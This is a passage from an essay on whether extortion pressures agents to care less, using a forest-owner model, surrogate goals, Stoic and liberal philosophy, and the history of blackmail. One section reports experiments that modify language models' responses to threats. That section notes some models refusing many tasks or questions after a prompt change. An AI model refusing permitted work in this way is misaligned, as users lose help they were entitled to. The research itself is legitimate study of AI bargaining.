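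This selection also requires weak policing. If courts, allies or defences make threats unprofitable, owners who care grow at the same rate as everyone else and their share stays at 90%.

Finally, competition favors detached owners only if caring brings no gain that makes up for the losses. If caring owners trust each other enough to share fire crews and skip expensive contracts, and this adds 2 percentage points to their growth, extortion no longer reduces their share. If it adds 3, they grow at 6% and the detached owners' share shrinks. Detached owners can imitate some of this, because keeping promises is often profitable. Carlsmith suspects that competition would preserve cooperation among the strong better than kindness to the weak. Caring owners would therefore have an advantage only when breaking a promise would be profitable and their partners can still rely on them to keep it.

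## Can an owner resist threats without caring less?

Extortionists profit only when owners pay, so threatening an owner who loves its forests but never pays is as unprofitable as threatening one who doesn't mind if they burn. This is the main objection to the erosion argument, because it suggests that refusing to pay is a better defence than caring less.

The strongest form of the objection is that an owner's values are separate from how it answers threats. Its values rank outcomes, such as a standing forest above a burnt one, while its policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, including when a rival makes a demand. Many policies are compatible with the same ranking, so the owner can choose the one that leads to the outcomes it ranks highest. In the forest model, an owner known to pay loses 500 a round. An owner known to refuse gets no threats, keeps the 500 and all ten forests,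 and still values each forest at 100. Visible indifference would stop the same threats, but the owner would then do nothing about the beetles and would sell to the timber company for 20. By its own values, an owner that loves its forests therefore does better to refuse threats than to care less.

Updateless decision theory, a theory of rational choice, builds in a way to resist threats without caring less. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* explains that agents following this theory choose the best overall policy instead of the best act at each moment. People may find that harder. Koons (1994) observes that the philosopher David Gauthier's argument that justice is rational depends first on the assumption that human decision-making can be reshaped. Owners who want to refuse threats while still caring need a similar flexibility, because they have to change how they decide without changing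 what they want.

If the rival threatens a forest and demands 40 to spare it, the caring owner loses 50 on average by refusing, so paying looks better at that moment. An indifferent owner isn't tempted to pay.

### A policy of refusal

An owner can adopt a fixed policy of refusal without changing their values, because the policy applies only to demands backed by threats. They can still treat the beetles, turn down the timber company and grieve if a forest burns.

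Refusing can also help an owner in later dealings. In a bargaining model by Hwang, of the University of Colorado Boulder, one side makes offers and the other can veto them. If the vetoer gives in to brinkmanship even once, the proposer will learn that she is weak and make her worse offers, so she may do better by setting a threshold and sticking to it. Rivals also have to believe the policy. Slantchev's *National Security Strategy* (2014) describes three ways to make a commitment credible: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing future payoffs and manipulating risk.

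An owner who refuses to pay will still face some threats. Suppose rivals would make ten threats a round against an owner who pays, demanding 40 each time, and only three against one who refuses. Paying would cost 400 a round. Refusing would lose an average of one and a half forests, worth 150 in total, or 50 per threat. Refusing would still be the smaller loss with seven threats a round, but the owner would lose forests that paying would have saved.

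Hostages bear the harm when an owner refuses to pay, which matters more when they are people. Suppose kidnappers take ten people a year from a community that pays, and all ten come home. If the community refuses, kidnappers take only three, but one or two of them die. Fewer people are held captive and the community saves a lot of money, but more people die. Refusing saves lives only if paying attracts many more kidnappings or fails to protect the hostages. If paying led to 20 kidnappings a year and one in ten hostages died despite the payment, two people would die each year, compared with an average of 1.5 if the community refused.

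The Roman Senate accepted this kind of loss after Cannae, and a community can do so and still care. But an owner that has to watch its hostages suffer year after year has a motive to feel less, even if its policy works.

### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal is meant to keep threats from harming what the owner cares about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and Baumann published it in 2017, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation. Baumann gives the following example.

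1. Alice wants money, but she wants even more to stay alive. Bob can therefore demand money by threatening to kill her.
2. Alice adds a new goal. She now cares strongly that nobody makes a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 centimetres.
3. Bob learns of this and threatens to make the sphere instead.
4. Alice responds as she would have responded to the death threat, so she may still pay. If she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, the world contains one more platinum sphere and Alice is alive.

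The new goal shouldn't interfere with the old ones. Spheres of exactly that size hardly ever occur, so Alice won't spend much time preventing them. Baumann prefers a dormant version, in which she objects to a sphere only if someone makes it to carry out a threat. That requires a reliable way to tell threats from mutually beneficial trade, which he considers quite difficult.

Bob also mustn't be able to threaten both goals at once. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a death threat would threaten both that and her original goal. Even with the sphere, Bob might also threaten to kill her, to put more pressure on her. Baumann therefore suggests that Alice should mind bigger spheres more, so that Bob can raise the stakes by threatening to use more platinum, without also threatening to kill her.

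Bob has to believe that Alice really cares about spheres, or he will go on threatening her life. Once she does care, she has a reason to hide it, because revealing it might bring threats. Baumann thinks it is easier for her to announce the change before she makes it.

Finally, the change should be neutral towards the threatener, making threats against Alice neither more nor less attractive. If they become more attractive, she will lose more to extortion, and if they become less attractive, she risks the punishment that any change hostile to threateners invites. Neutrality is hard to arrange. A solid sphere of that size would weigh about 880 kilograms and contain tens of millions of dollars' worth of platinum, so few extortionists could threaten to make one. But such a threat is presumably legal, unlike a death threat, which makes it more attractive. Advances in mining could also make platinum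 cheaper and the threat easier to carry out.

Even a perfect surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion. Suppose an owner faces ten demands for 50 each and refuses half. It pays 250 and loses 250 in burnt forests. With a surrogate goal, it still pays 250 but loses no forests. An owner that always pays gains nothing from a surrogate goal, and in the growth example it would still fall behind detached owners. Baumann acknowledges that extorted resources could also make a malicious agent more powerful.

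A surrogate goal adds a pointless value to the owner's existing ones without removing any. Baumann doubts that people could easily adopt such a goal on purpose, though he suggests that strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books might be similar.

### Objections to surrogate goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who independently considered a similar idea, objected that the modified agent wouldn't want to stay as it is. Alice now really minds platinum spheres, so she has a reason to protect this new goal with another surrogate goal, and so on. She might also want to delete the goal so that nobody can threaten her through it. Baumann replies that she could come to care about keeping her new values, though he isn't sure this is satisfactory. An agent that chooses whole policies wouldn't have this problem, because it could treat sphere threats as serious without changing its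 values.

Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes two more obstacles. The first is that rivals may have private information. Suppose the owner would pay 50 under either threat and thinks that threatening the forest costs the rival 10, the same as threatening the surrogate goal, but the rival has found a way to threaten the forest for 6. The rival threatens the forest because it makes 44 that way and only 40 by threatening the surrogate. To redirect the threat, the owner would have to be willing to pay more than 54 when the rival threatens the surrogate. An owner that knows less about its rivals has to overpay by more to be safe.

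The other obstacle is that the best evidence of what an owner values is what it does when no one is threatening it. If it treats its beetles every spring but does nothing about platinum spheres, a rival has little reason to believe that it cares about the spheres. The owner could spend money on preventing them, but that is the interference a surrogate goal is supposed to avoid. Baumann hopes that AI systems could be built so that everyone can inspect their goals.

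A surrogate goal may also fail to divert threats when many people love the hostage. If Alice's relatives also want her to live, a death threat pressures the whole family while a sphere threat pressures only Alice, so Bob may prefer the death threat. The relatives could all adopt the same surrogate goal, but they would have to agree on one, and some might prefer a goal that attracts fewer threats.

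I think the most serious objection is that once the forest is safe, the owner is tempted to appoint a tougher delegate. If it refuses a surrogate threat, it loses nothing that it originally cared about, while paying still costs 50. A rival that expects a tougher delegate will go back to threatening the forest, so the owner has to settle how its delegate will respond before it relies on the protection. CLR's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* includes handing decisions to a successor with a surrogate goal among the commitments that AI systems could make in advance.

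### Teaching language models to mind burnt money

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to make language models respond to a harmless threat the same way they respond to a harmful one. Their surrogate goal was to prevent a threatener from burning its own money. A company that would have spent $100 on advertisements attacking a competitor can threaten to burn $100 instead. This goal avoids the problem with platinum prices, because the threatener can always burn exactly what the real threat would have cost.

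The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo demands that David, a restaurant owner, buy a listing in its directory. ScamCo threatens either to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant or to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a pointless version, in which the threatener would spend the money on something irrelevant, such as baking pineapple pizzas.

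Before the test could begin, the researchers had to give the models detailed instructions, with examples of threats to take seriously and threats to ignore. Some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the task trivial, since a model that refuses everything already treats all threats alike. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones.

They compared four methods:

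- **A single prompt** explaining surrogate goals and telling the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning**, in which they trained GPT-3.5 to answer money-burning threats as a model had answered the matching real threats. They used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.
- **Three-step scaffolding**, in which a program consults the model in separate conversations. The model first decides whether the text contains a money-burning threat. If so, it rewrites the threat as an ordinary one in a second conversation. In a third, which doesn't mention surrogate goals, it decides whether to give in.
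- **Scaffolding with a fine-tuned translator**, which is the same except that they trained a model specially for the rewriting.

For each scenario, they sampled 20 answers and counted how often the model gave in. The main measure was the squared difference between how often it gave in to the real threat before the change and how often it gave in to the money-burning threat afterwards. They corrected this for chance, because even an unchanged model would rarely give in exactly as often in two sets of 20 answers.

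Fine-tuning matched the original behavior best, with scaffolding close behind and the single prompt far behind. The ranking changed in a test for side effects, which used 1,216 further scenarios where the model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. A model that had taken the goal too literally might, for instance, campaign against artists who burn banknotes.

| Method | Match between surrogate and real threats | Approximate change in behavior when there was no threat |
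|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, answering at once | Poor | More than 10 percentage points |
| Single prompt, reasoning first | Poor | Just over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three-step scaffolding | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

Scaffolding and fine-tuning also left responses to real threats almost unchanged and had little or no effect on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The single prompt, however, made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of these tests, apparently because the model refused more questions. GPT-4 did as well on the tests as it had without the prompt, but it refused far more often to answer a set of statements about attitudes such as ambition and deference.

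Scaffolding had the fewest side effects because it separates finding and translating a threat from deciding how to respond. If the model finds no money-burning threat in the first step, it answers the original question with the original instructions, so surrogate goals don't affect the answer. If it finds one and translates it correctly, the final conversation contains only an ordinary threat, and the model deciding whether to pay can't refuse on the grounds that burnt money does its user no harm. This removes the delegate's reason to bargain harder, but not that of the owner who set it up. Scaffolding also avoids the risk that training a delegate will change its behavior elsewhere, at least when the owner leaves out the fine-tuned translator.

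The method depends on every step working. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results. All the models are now old. Newer ones may well translate better, but they may also be more likely to detect something odd about the threat they receive.

A larger gap is that the experiments tested only the target, not whether an extortionist would agree to burn money instead of spreading rumours. Unless the extortionist would, the hostage is no safer. The models could also only give in or refuse. A real owner facing arson might hire guards, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response would be to a rival that threatens to burn its own cash. Oesterheld and colleagues point out a similar problem with third parties, since a real threat may draw in someone who would not get involved over the surrogate threat.

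### Wanting extortionists punished

Indifference removes the owner's motive to pay, while a desire to see extortionists punished adds a motive to retaliate. As the example of the vengeful owner in the previous section showed, rivals that know about this desire may never make the threat, and the owner still loves the forests.

Punishment can deter threats even if it hurts the owner more than the rival. Slantchev rejects the common claim that a credible threat must hurt the opponent more than the person who carries it out. In the forest model, a rival makes 40 from each threat, so 45 of damage is enough to deter it. Suppose the owner loses 60 by inflicting that damage. An owner that pays and then retaliates loses 110, compared with 50 if it only pays. Retaliating still leaves the owner better off if deterrence prevents more than 55% of the threats it would otherwise face.

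That calculation assumes that the quarrel ends there. If each act of revenge provokes another half the time, one act leads to an average of two, including the first. If it provokes another nine times in ten, the average is ten, and some of the replies will be fires. Rivals may also punish the owner for adopting the desire. For this reason, Baumann suggests introducing a surrogate goal before any defence that harms threateners, so that their punishment falls on the surrogate.

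Mistaking an honest offer for a threat is also dangerous. Suppose an owner receives 100 honest offers for every real threat and misreads 1% of the offers. It will then punish one innocent party for every extortionist, and the innocent party may be vengeful too.

An owner that *enjoys* punishing extortionists might provoke threats in order to punish them, but one that merely hates to see extortion go unpunished has no reason to want more of it. Limiting the punishment to the rival's own money or equipment would avoid creating new hostages. This should also work quite well against a growth maximizer, which values resources above all, but not against a rival with nothing left to lose.

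Retaliation also raises a moral problem, because it can't bring back a forest that has burned. Finkelstein (2022), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, asks whether an act that would otherwise be wrong can become permissible because it carries out a threat that someone was justified in making. One of her examples is the old common-law rule that let police use deadly force against suspected felons who fled and ignored an order to stop. An owner may be justified in threatening terrible revenge if that would prevent every fire, but not in taking it. If the owner cares about the people its revenge would hurt, it may hesitate. It might have to care less about them to make the threat work, so vengefulness can cause its own form of value erosion.

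### Protection by a majority

Owners can face a rival together. At the end of his essay on strategy-stealing, Christiano suggests that a majority could stop the party making threats. The owners in that majority can care about different things, such as forests, a language or a temple, as long as they would all rather live without extortion.

Suppose a league of owners catches half of all extortionists. A rival that makes 40 from each threat will stop making threats if the fine is more than 80. If the league costs 2,000 a round to run and 100 owners split that equally, each pays 20, far less than the 500 that an unprotected owner loses in the forest model. The league can therefore deter the rival without any forest burning or any owner changing what they value.

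But each owner would prefer the others to pay. An owner who leaves the league saves 20 and is still safe if the league punishes every extortionist it catches. The league could protect only its members, which would give outsiders a strong reason to join but would make it resemble a protection racket. Taxation is a cleaner solution if the majority is strong enough to collect the tax.

The majority also has to act while it is still a majority. In the growth example where detached owners collect the payments, caring owners lose their majority after about 31 periods. And the league needs access to the place where the harm would happen. It can guard a forest, but to stop Alice from mistreating animals on her own land, it would have to inspect her land and everyone else's.

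A rival with a big enough hostage can threaten the league itself. A rival that could release a plague, for example, might demand that the league leave it alone. The members would again have to decide whether to refuse a threat while still caring about what it endangers, but with far more at stake.

Surrogate goals could help an owner resist threats without caring less. Baumann speculates that agents might choose a widely shared surrogate goal if those who share it are together powerful enough to prohibit threats. They would first have to agree on the goal.

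### How the defences compare

| Defence | Threats it deters | Harm if a rival carries out a threat | Effect on the owner's values | What must be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Those made for payment | The hostage suffers in full | None directly, though repeated grief may wear the owner down | The owner keeps refusing under pressure, and rivals expect it to |
| Surrogate goal | None, but it redirects them | Almost none | Adds a pointless goal | Rivals believe in the goal and find it at least as good a target |
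| Wanting extortionists punished | Those that earn less than the punishment costs the rival | The hostage suffers, and the quarrel may spread | Adds a wish to punish, and may weaken concern for the rival's people | The owner can identify and hurt the rival, and mistakes are rare |
| Collective protection | Those from rivals that the group can find and overpower | The hostage suffers in full | None | A majority forms in time and stays together |
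| Indifference | Those whose profit depends on the lost attachment | The forest burns just the same, but the owner minds less | Destroys the attachment | The rival can see the change, and the remaining attachment is too small to exploit |

The first four methods can all fail against an anonymous criminal who attacks thousands of strangers. He won't learn that one of them always refuses, and he has no reason to study anyone's surrogate goals. If nobody can find him, neither revenge nor a league will deter him. One victim's indifference won't deter him either. It only makes the losses hurt less, which may be a strong reason to care less for someone who has suffered many of them, but doesn't improve the victim's bargaining position.

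Indifference has an advantage over refusal when the rival knows the owner well and the owner can't keep to its policy. An owner might announce three times that it will never pay, hold out for a day each time, and then pay because it can't bear to lose the forest. Its rival might also not want a surrogate, be too well protected for the owner to hurt, and be stronger than any league the owner could join. If the owner stopped loving the forest and the rival could see that, the threats would end. Otherwise, they would continue as long as the owner gave in.

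## Is caring less always a loss, and by whose standard?

An owner that always gives in may find that indifference is the only defence it can keep up. Under the erosion argument, becoming indifferent is a loss because the owner would have rejected the change beforehand. But people are sometimes glad to have stopped caring about something, and some philosophers have recommended caring less as a way to become free.

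### The inner citadel

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1969) describes a tyrant who threatens a man with prison, the loss of his property, or the exile or death of the people he loves. If the man no longer cares about property or prison and has killed his natural affections, the tyrant can't make him obey. Berlin calls this the retreat to the inner citadel. He compares it to a ruler who gives up territory because the borders are too long to defend, and to someone with a wounded leg who cuts it off and learns to want nothing that requires it.

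Berlin grants that self-denial can bring serenity and strength, but he denies that it makes anyone freer. He sees it as a noble version of sour grapes, in which people decide that what they can't get isn't worth having. If people became free by wanting only what they could get, a tyrant could free his subjects by conditioning them to like the life he had chosen for them. They would feel free, but Berlin thinks they would have the opposite of political freedom.

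*Isaiah Berlin's Liberal Humanism* (Spisiak, 2023) quotes a later definition in which Berlin says that freedom depends on how many doors are open to a person, whether or not the person wants to walk through them. By this measure, a prisoner who stops wanting to leave is no freer, because the door is still locked. Extortion can be different. If a rival can see that an owner no longer cares about its forests, the threats stop, and the owner can keep both its forests and its money. Caring less has then opened a door, although the owner has less wish to use it. Berlin's complaint applies in full only when the rival can't see the indifference and the threats continue.

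Berlin's last objection is that nobody alive is ever completely secure, so destroying everything through which one can be hurt leads logically to suicide. An owner needn't go that far if it can stop at a safe valuation, such as 19 in the forest model. But if a rival can widen its threats at no extra cost, there is no such stopping point, and the owner would have to keep giving things up, much as Berlin feared.

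Berlin also suggests that people are most tempted to retreat inwards when the world is especially cruel or unjust. He links the Stoics, a school of ancient philosophers, to the fall of the Greek democracies, and a similar movement in Germany to the misery after the Thirty Years' War. If he is right, whole cultures have responded to coercion by wanting less. His evidence is mostly that the dates fit, and he says only that this may have happened.

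### What a Stoic keeps

The Stoic Epictetus had experienced coercion himself. He had been a slave, and the emperor Domitian banished him from Rome in about AD 89, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epictetus*.

Epictetus, in *Discourses*, argues that the only thing fully in our power is how we use our impressions of the world. Our bodies, property, friends, brothers and children aren't in our power. People who stake their happiness on these things put themselves at the mercy of whoever can grant or withhold them. Emerson's idea that a person's investment in a goal gives others power is very similar. Someone who stakes nothing on these things can tell a tyrant that he may chain a leg, but not even Zeus can overpower the will.

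Epictetus didn't think this excused anyone from their duties. In his story of the Roman senator Helvidius Priscus, Priscus was better at his job because he was less attached to his life. The emperor Vespasian ordered him to stay away from the Senate. Priscus replied that he had to attend as long as he was a senator, and that if anyone asked his opinion he had to say what he thought right. When Vespasian threatened to kill him, Priscus answered that it was the emperor's part to kill and his own to die without fear.

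Family ties survive as well. Epictetus says he shouldn't be unmoved like a statue, but should keep up his relations as a son, brother, father and citizen. He says his tie is to the good and not to his father, which sounds heartless, but he believes the good lies in a well-trained will, and that a person with such a will treats a father as a son should. If the father takes the son's money, the son still has his honor, loyalty and affection. Sadler's *Explaining Epictetus on Love and Friendships* also rejects the common picture of Stoics as withdrawing from their families.

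Stoic affection is unusual, though, because it consists in how one treats a loved one and leaves no room for distress at losing them. In the *Enchiridion*, Epictetus advises people kissing their child or spouse to remind themselves that they are kissing a human being, so that they won't be disturbed when that person dies.

A Stoic owner that saw itself as the forest's guardian would treat the beetles and stay calm if a rival burned the trees. But it would also be detached from its money. Epictetus says the good man will let anyone who wants his land or his servants take them. A rival would have to fight a growth maximizer for anything it owned, but might get a tenth of a Stoic's holdings just by asking, unless the Stoic thought it had a duty to defend them for somebody else. Stoic detachment makes it hard to force a person to do wrong, but it was never meant to protect an estate. An owner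 that adopted it to keep its share of the world's resources might therefore fail to keep it.

### Choosing and drifting

The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes to explain what he called adaptive preferences, which people hold because they believe the alternatives are out of reach, not because of the merits of what they prefer. Elster thought that such preferences undermine autonomy. He did not think the same of *character planning*, in which people recognise their limits and deliberately shape their wants to fit them.

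As Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, points out, the two processes look very similar, and Elster never quite managed to separate them. Colburn finds three possible distinctions in Elster's work and rejects each:

- Elster describes adaptation as purely causal, but character planning has causes too.
- Adaptation happens without our noticing, but so does getting hungry, and hunger is no threat to autonomy.
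- Drives produce adaptive preferences, while character planning comes from preferences about what to prefer. But those can be suspect as well. Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, of a woman who doesn't want to wash the dishes but has learned to want to be an obedient wife. It isn't obvious that she would be more autonomous if she trained herself to like washing up.

Colburn's own test is whether the influence is covert, meaning that the person can't be aware of what explains their preference. A fox that realised it was calling the grapes sour only because it couldn't reach them would find it hard to keep believing they were sour. Someone who plans their own character doesn't have this difficulty, because they already know why they are changing.

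Two hypothetical owners used to value each forest at 100 and now value it at 19. The first worked out that 19 was the safe level, wrote down its reasons and trained itself to value each forest at that level. The second paid several ransoms, stopped visiting and came to find the trees gloomy. By Colburn's test, only the first owner's change was autonomous. If the second owner understood that the ransoms had made the trees look gloomy, it might reconsider its view of them.

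Elster also noticed that adaptation tends to change preferences more than the situation requires, while a planner can stop at exactly the right point. The owner that drifted could easily have ended up at 3. Even a planner might go too far if practising indifference had side effects, though the experiments on suppressed compassion are too weak to show that it would.

The owner that planned its indifference still faces objections. A person who hands a wallet to a robber knows why, but nobody calls that a free choice. Colburn's test explains what is wrong with influences people can't see, but an owner under threat can see the influence. Its forests also aren't out of reach, as the grapes were for the fox, because the owner could keep them if no one were demanding payment.

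Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen object to adaptive preferences for a different reason. They argue that people who adapt to deprivation turn away from objectively good things, and that this hinders social progress. On this view, whether the owner has cut itself off from something worth having matters more than how carefully it planned its indifference. The objection would apply to both owners if a life with forests in it is better than one without. But someone has to decide what is objectively good, and people who live with a constraint may reasonably resent outsiders telling them that their contentment doesn't count.

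Neither approach settles every case, but together they give a reasonable rule. A preference formed under threat deserves more weight if the person knows where it came from, and less if it has made them lose something they had good reason to want. The planner and the owner that drifted both lost something of that kind, but only the planner knows where the preference came from.

### Valuing something you could lose

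Some philosophers think that an owner can't protect itself completely from threats without ceasing to value anything. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, distinguishes valuing something from believing that it is valuable. People can believe that thousands of paintings are valuable while valuing only a few. According to Scheffler, valuing something normally has four parts:

1. a belief that it is valuable;
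2. a tendency to feel various emotions about it, depending on what happens to it;
3. a tendency to feel that those emotions are deserved;
4. a readiness to treat facts about it as reasons to act.

He also finds "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing a thing and wanting it to last. If an owner said it valued its forest but felt nothing at news of a fire and saw no reason to put it out, it would be using the word "valued" strangely. Big Questions Online's *What Is the Role of Love in Human Freedom?* presents the similar view that people feel anxious, and not merely afraid, when something threatens what they value.

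Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal life, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He expects that few people would be indifferent to this, even though they wouldn't be there to see it. If he is right, people care about more than their own experiences. The thought of the asteroid might distress them, but only because the destruction already matters to them. For the same reason, a pill that removed an owner's distress about fires would not give the owner what it wanted, which was for the forest to stand.

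Scheffler returned to the subject in a 2025 book. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, reviewing it in the London Review of Books (*One Life to Lead*), quotes him as writing that "Only a person who valued nothing could achieve emotional invulnerability." Scheffler thinks that would mean giving up far too much, because attachments are most of what a human life consists of.

An owner that refuses to give in to extortion can still grieve what it loses, but a rival gains nothing from that grief, so being emotionally vulnerable doesn't by itself leave an owner open to extortion. An owner could also value things that nobody can harm, such as a theorem in geometry or the fact that its grandparents planted the oaks. So an owner can be completely safe from loss and still value some things, but not forests or people.

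A Stoic would object that a father can value his son without being open to distress. Scheffler says only that valuing *normally* involves these emotions, so there can be exceptions. But the Stoic father has trained away one of the four parts of valuing, and on Scheffler's account he values his son less completely than a father who would be heartbroken. That does not necessarily make him a worse father, particularly in an emergency.

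The asteroid example also suggests how threats could wear down attachments without anyone trying to care less. Scheffler suggests that people who knew about the asteroid would lose interest in projects that take a long time to succeed or to deliver their benefits, such as cancer research. If repeated threats leave a forest with a 5% chance of burning each year, an oak planted today has less than a 1% chance of lasting a century, and its owner might well stop planting oaks. At first that would only be a sensible response to the odds, and the owner should start again once the danger had passed. But Scheffler thinks that people may also become less emotionally invested in such projects, and then less convinced that they are worthwhile. He acknowledges that these are conjectures, and they can't be tested by experiment.

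### When the threat was exposure

The best counterexample to the claim that caring less is a loss comes from the history of blackmail. For more than two centuries, criminals in Britain made money by threatening to reveal that men were homosexual. In the eighteenth century, sodomy carried the death penalty. The journalist Becky Little describes soldiers in London who repeatedly demanded money from the same man. Some victims kept paying, while others brought the blackmailer before a magistrate. Weeks (2003) recalls in *How open attitudes shut out extortion* that an 1885 law, which made virtually all sex between men illegal, even in private, became known as the "blackmailer's charter".

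This kind of blackmail has lost much of its force. Weeks, reviewing a history of the subject by Angus McLaren, says that lesbians and gay men who came out from the 1960s onwards drastically reduced the opportunities for it. McLaren (2008), in *Blackmail isn't what it used to be*, also credits legal reform, and notes that British politicians who wanted to decriminalise homosexuality argued that the existing law encouraged blackmail. Another reason he gives for the decline is that people can now sell secrets to newspapers. He doesn't claim that sexual blackmail has disappeared, and he was writing during the trial of two men accused of demanding £50,000 over recordings that referred to a member of the royal family.

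At least three changes made the threat weaker, and only one of them happened inside the victims:

- The law changed, so exposure no longer led to prison.
- Other people became less hostile, so exposure did less damage to a man's job and friendships.
- Many gay people stopped being ashamed.

The first two work like a company's backups. A man could care about his liberty and his friends as much as ever, but the blackmailer could no longer take them away, whereas losing his shame would mean that he cared less.

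These changes didn't all happen at once. The National Archives describes a 1965 poll in which 63% of people disagreed that private homosexual acts should be a crime, but 93% thought that homosexuals needed medical or psychiatric treatment. Someone who came out that year still had a lot to lose, but coming out could make sense anyway. Suppose exposure would harm a man as much as losing £100, and a blackmailer takes £30 a year. After four years he has paid £120 and can still be exposed, so he would have done better to reveal the secret himself at the start. This defence works even if he is still ashamed. It only works for secrets, though, because the owner of a forest can't protect it from an extortionist by burning it first.

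Losing that shame doesn't seem like a kind of value erosion worth worrying about, because it let men stop hiding the people they loved. Forests are different, because an owner that stops loving its forest gains nothing except money. One way to tell a bad concern from a good one is to imagine that the extortionists have gone and ask how the concern would then affect the person who has it. Shame would still have made these men miserable without blackmailers, whereas the owner would enjoy its forest in peace if there were no arsonists.

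Extortion can push people towards either kind of caring less. A blackmailed man could escape by no longer being ashamed or by giving up the relationship he was hiding, and either would have ended the blackmailer's income. Weeks observes that the threat of exposure pushed people's private lives towards what society found acceptable. So the same pressure that gave some people a reason to throw off their shame must have led others to give up someone they loved.

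### Whose loss is it?

The history of blackmail shows a weakness in defining value erosion as a change the person would have rejected beforehand. In 1965, when nearly everyone thought homosexuality needed treatment, some gay men presumably thought so too. Such a man might have been appalled to learn that he would one day feel no shame about being gay. By this definition, losing that shame would count as value erosion, though we would call it a recovery.

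The earlier self can be wrong, but the later self isn't a reliable judge either. When an owner that has trained itself to value a forest at only 19 sells it to the timber company for 20, it counts a profit of 1, although its earlier self would have counted a heavy loss. The owner could go on like this for years, recording a small profit on every sale.

The later owner wouldn't want its old attachment back either. If someone offered to restore it for free, the owner would see this as an offer to start losing 500 a round to extortion again, in return for feelings about trees that it doesn't miss. An obedient AI system wouldn't help, because it serves the owner's present wishes and would decline the offer. Berlin's conditioned subjects are in the same position. They sincerely report that they are content, but they would say the same whether the conditioning had improved their lives or ruined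 them.

Scheffler distinguishes valuing something from believing that it is valuable. An owner can stop valuing its forest and still believe that forests are valuable, just as most people believe that other people's children matter without being attached to them. That belief doesn't cause grief or sleepless nights, but it may be enough for the owner to suspect that it has lost something. If the owner loses the belief too, it no longer has a standard of its own by which caring less is a loss.

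Feelings can fade without anything having gone wrong. According to Nagel's review, Scheffler asks why it is right for grief to subside when the reason for it, the person's death, never goes away. He answers that the living also have reasons to get on with their lives, and that these gradually prevail. A widow who laughs again hasn't betrayed anyone, but she can no longer do anything for her husband. An owner that has written off a living hostage is as calm as someone who has finished mourning, even though there may still be a person to rescue.

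### Keeping a way back

If we can't trust either self to judge alone, it makes sense to keep the change reversible until someone has compared the two. No established research covers how to do this for an owner under extortion, so what follows is reasoning from the forest model.

Regaining the attachment is of little use if the forests have already been cleared. Before the owner changes, it could sign a covenant that forbids selling or clearing them for a fixed period. The later owner would lose only that small profit on each forest, though it would resent the covenant much more if someone offered 90.

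The owner could write down what it loved about the forests, what it used to spend on them when nobody was threatening it, and why it decided to change. The reasons are especially useful because they let a later reader check whether the threat still exists. But records can preserve the belief that the forests are valuable much better than they can bring back the feeling, just as a person can read an old love letter and feel nothing.

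**Dissenters.** Some members of the group could keep caring as much as they do now and have the right to call for a review. They would still feel the loss and have a motive to speak up, which the records can't provide. But the rival could threaten them too. If they have no access to the group's money, it can't get a ransom from them, however much they love the trees. It could still demand that they keep quiet at the review, so the review should go ahead whether or not they ask for it.

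The change could lapse after ten years unless the group renews it. If the indifferent members decide on the renewal, they will always renew, so the decision has to include people who never changed. Some changes are also easier to end on schedule than others. A delegate's mandate can expire on a set date, and perhaps an edited motive could too. Someone who has spent ten years learning not to love a forest can't start loving it again on a set date, though regular visits might help.

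All of these make the indifference a weaker defence. A rival that knows the owner will care again in ten years can wait, so the owner gains only ten years of peace. That may be enough if it uses the time to form a league or build better firebreaks. But an owner that expects to love its forest again also has a reason to protect it now, and the rival can exploit that reason without waiting. The covenant's trustees would therefore have to refuse ransoms while paying for beetle treatment, which is what a caring owner with a policy of refusal already does. An owner that could set up such trustees and leave them alone might not have needed to become indifferent.

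The safeguards would preserve bad concerns as well as good ones. If gay men in 1965 had kept records and appointed dissenters before giving up their shame, the dissenters would have argued for bringing it back. A review therefore shouldn't automatically restore the old values. Reviewers should consider how the concern affected the owner's life. A man who reads that he once crossed the street to avoid being seen with his partner is unlikely to want that shame again, while an owner that reads about walking in its forest every spring might at least go back to see it.
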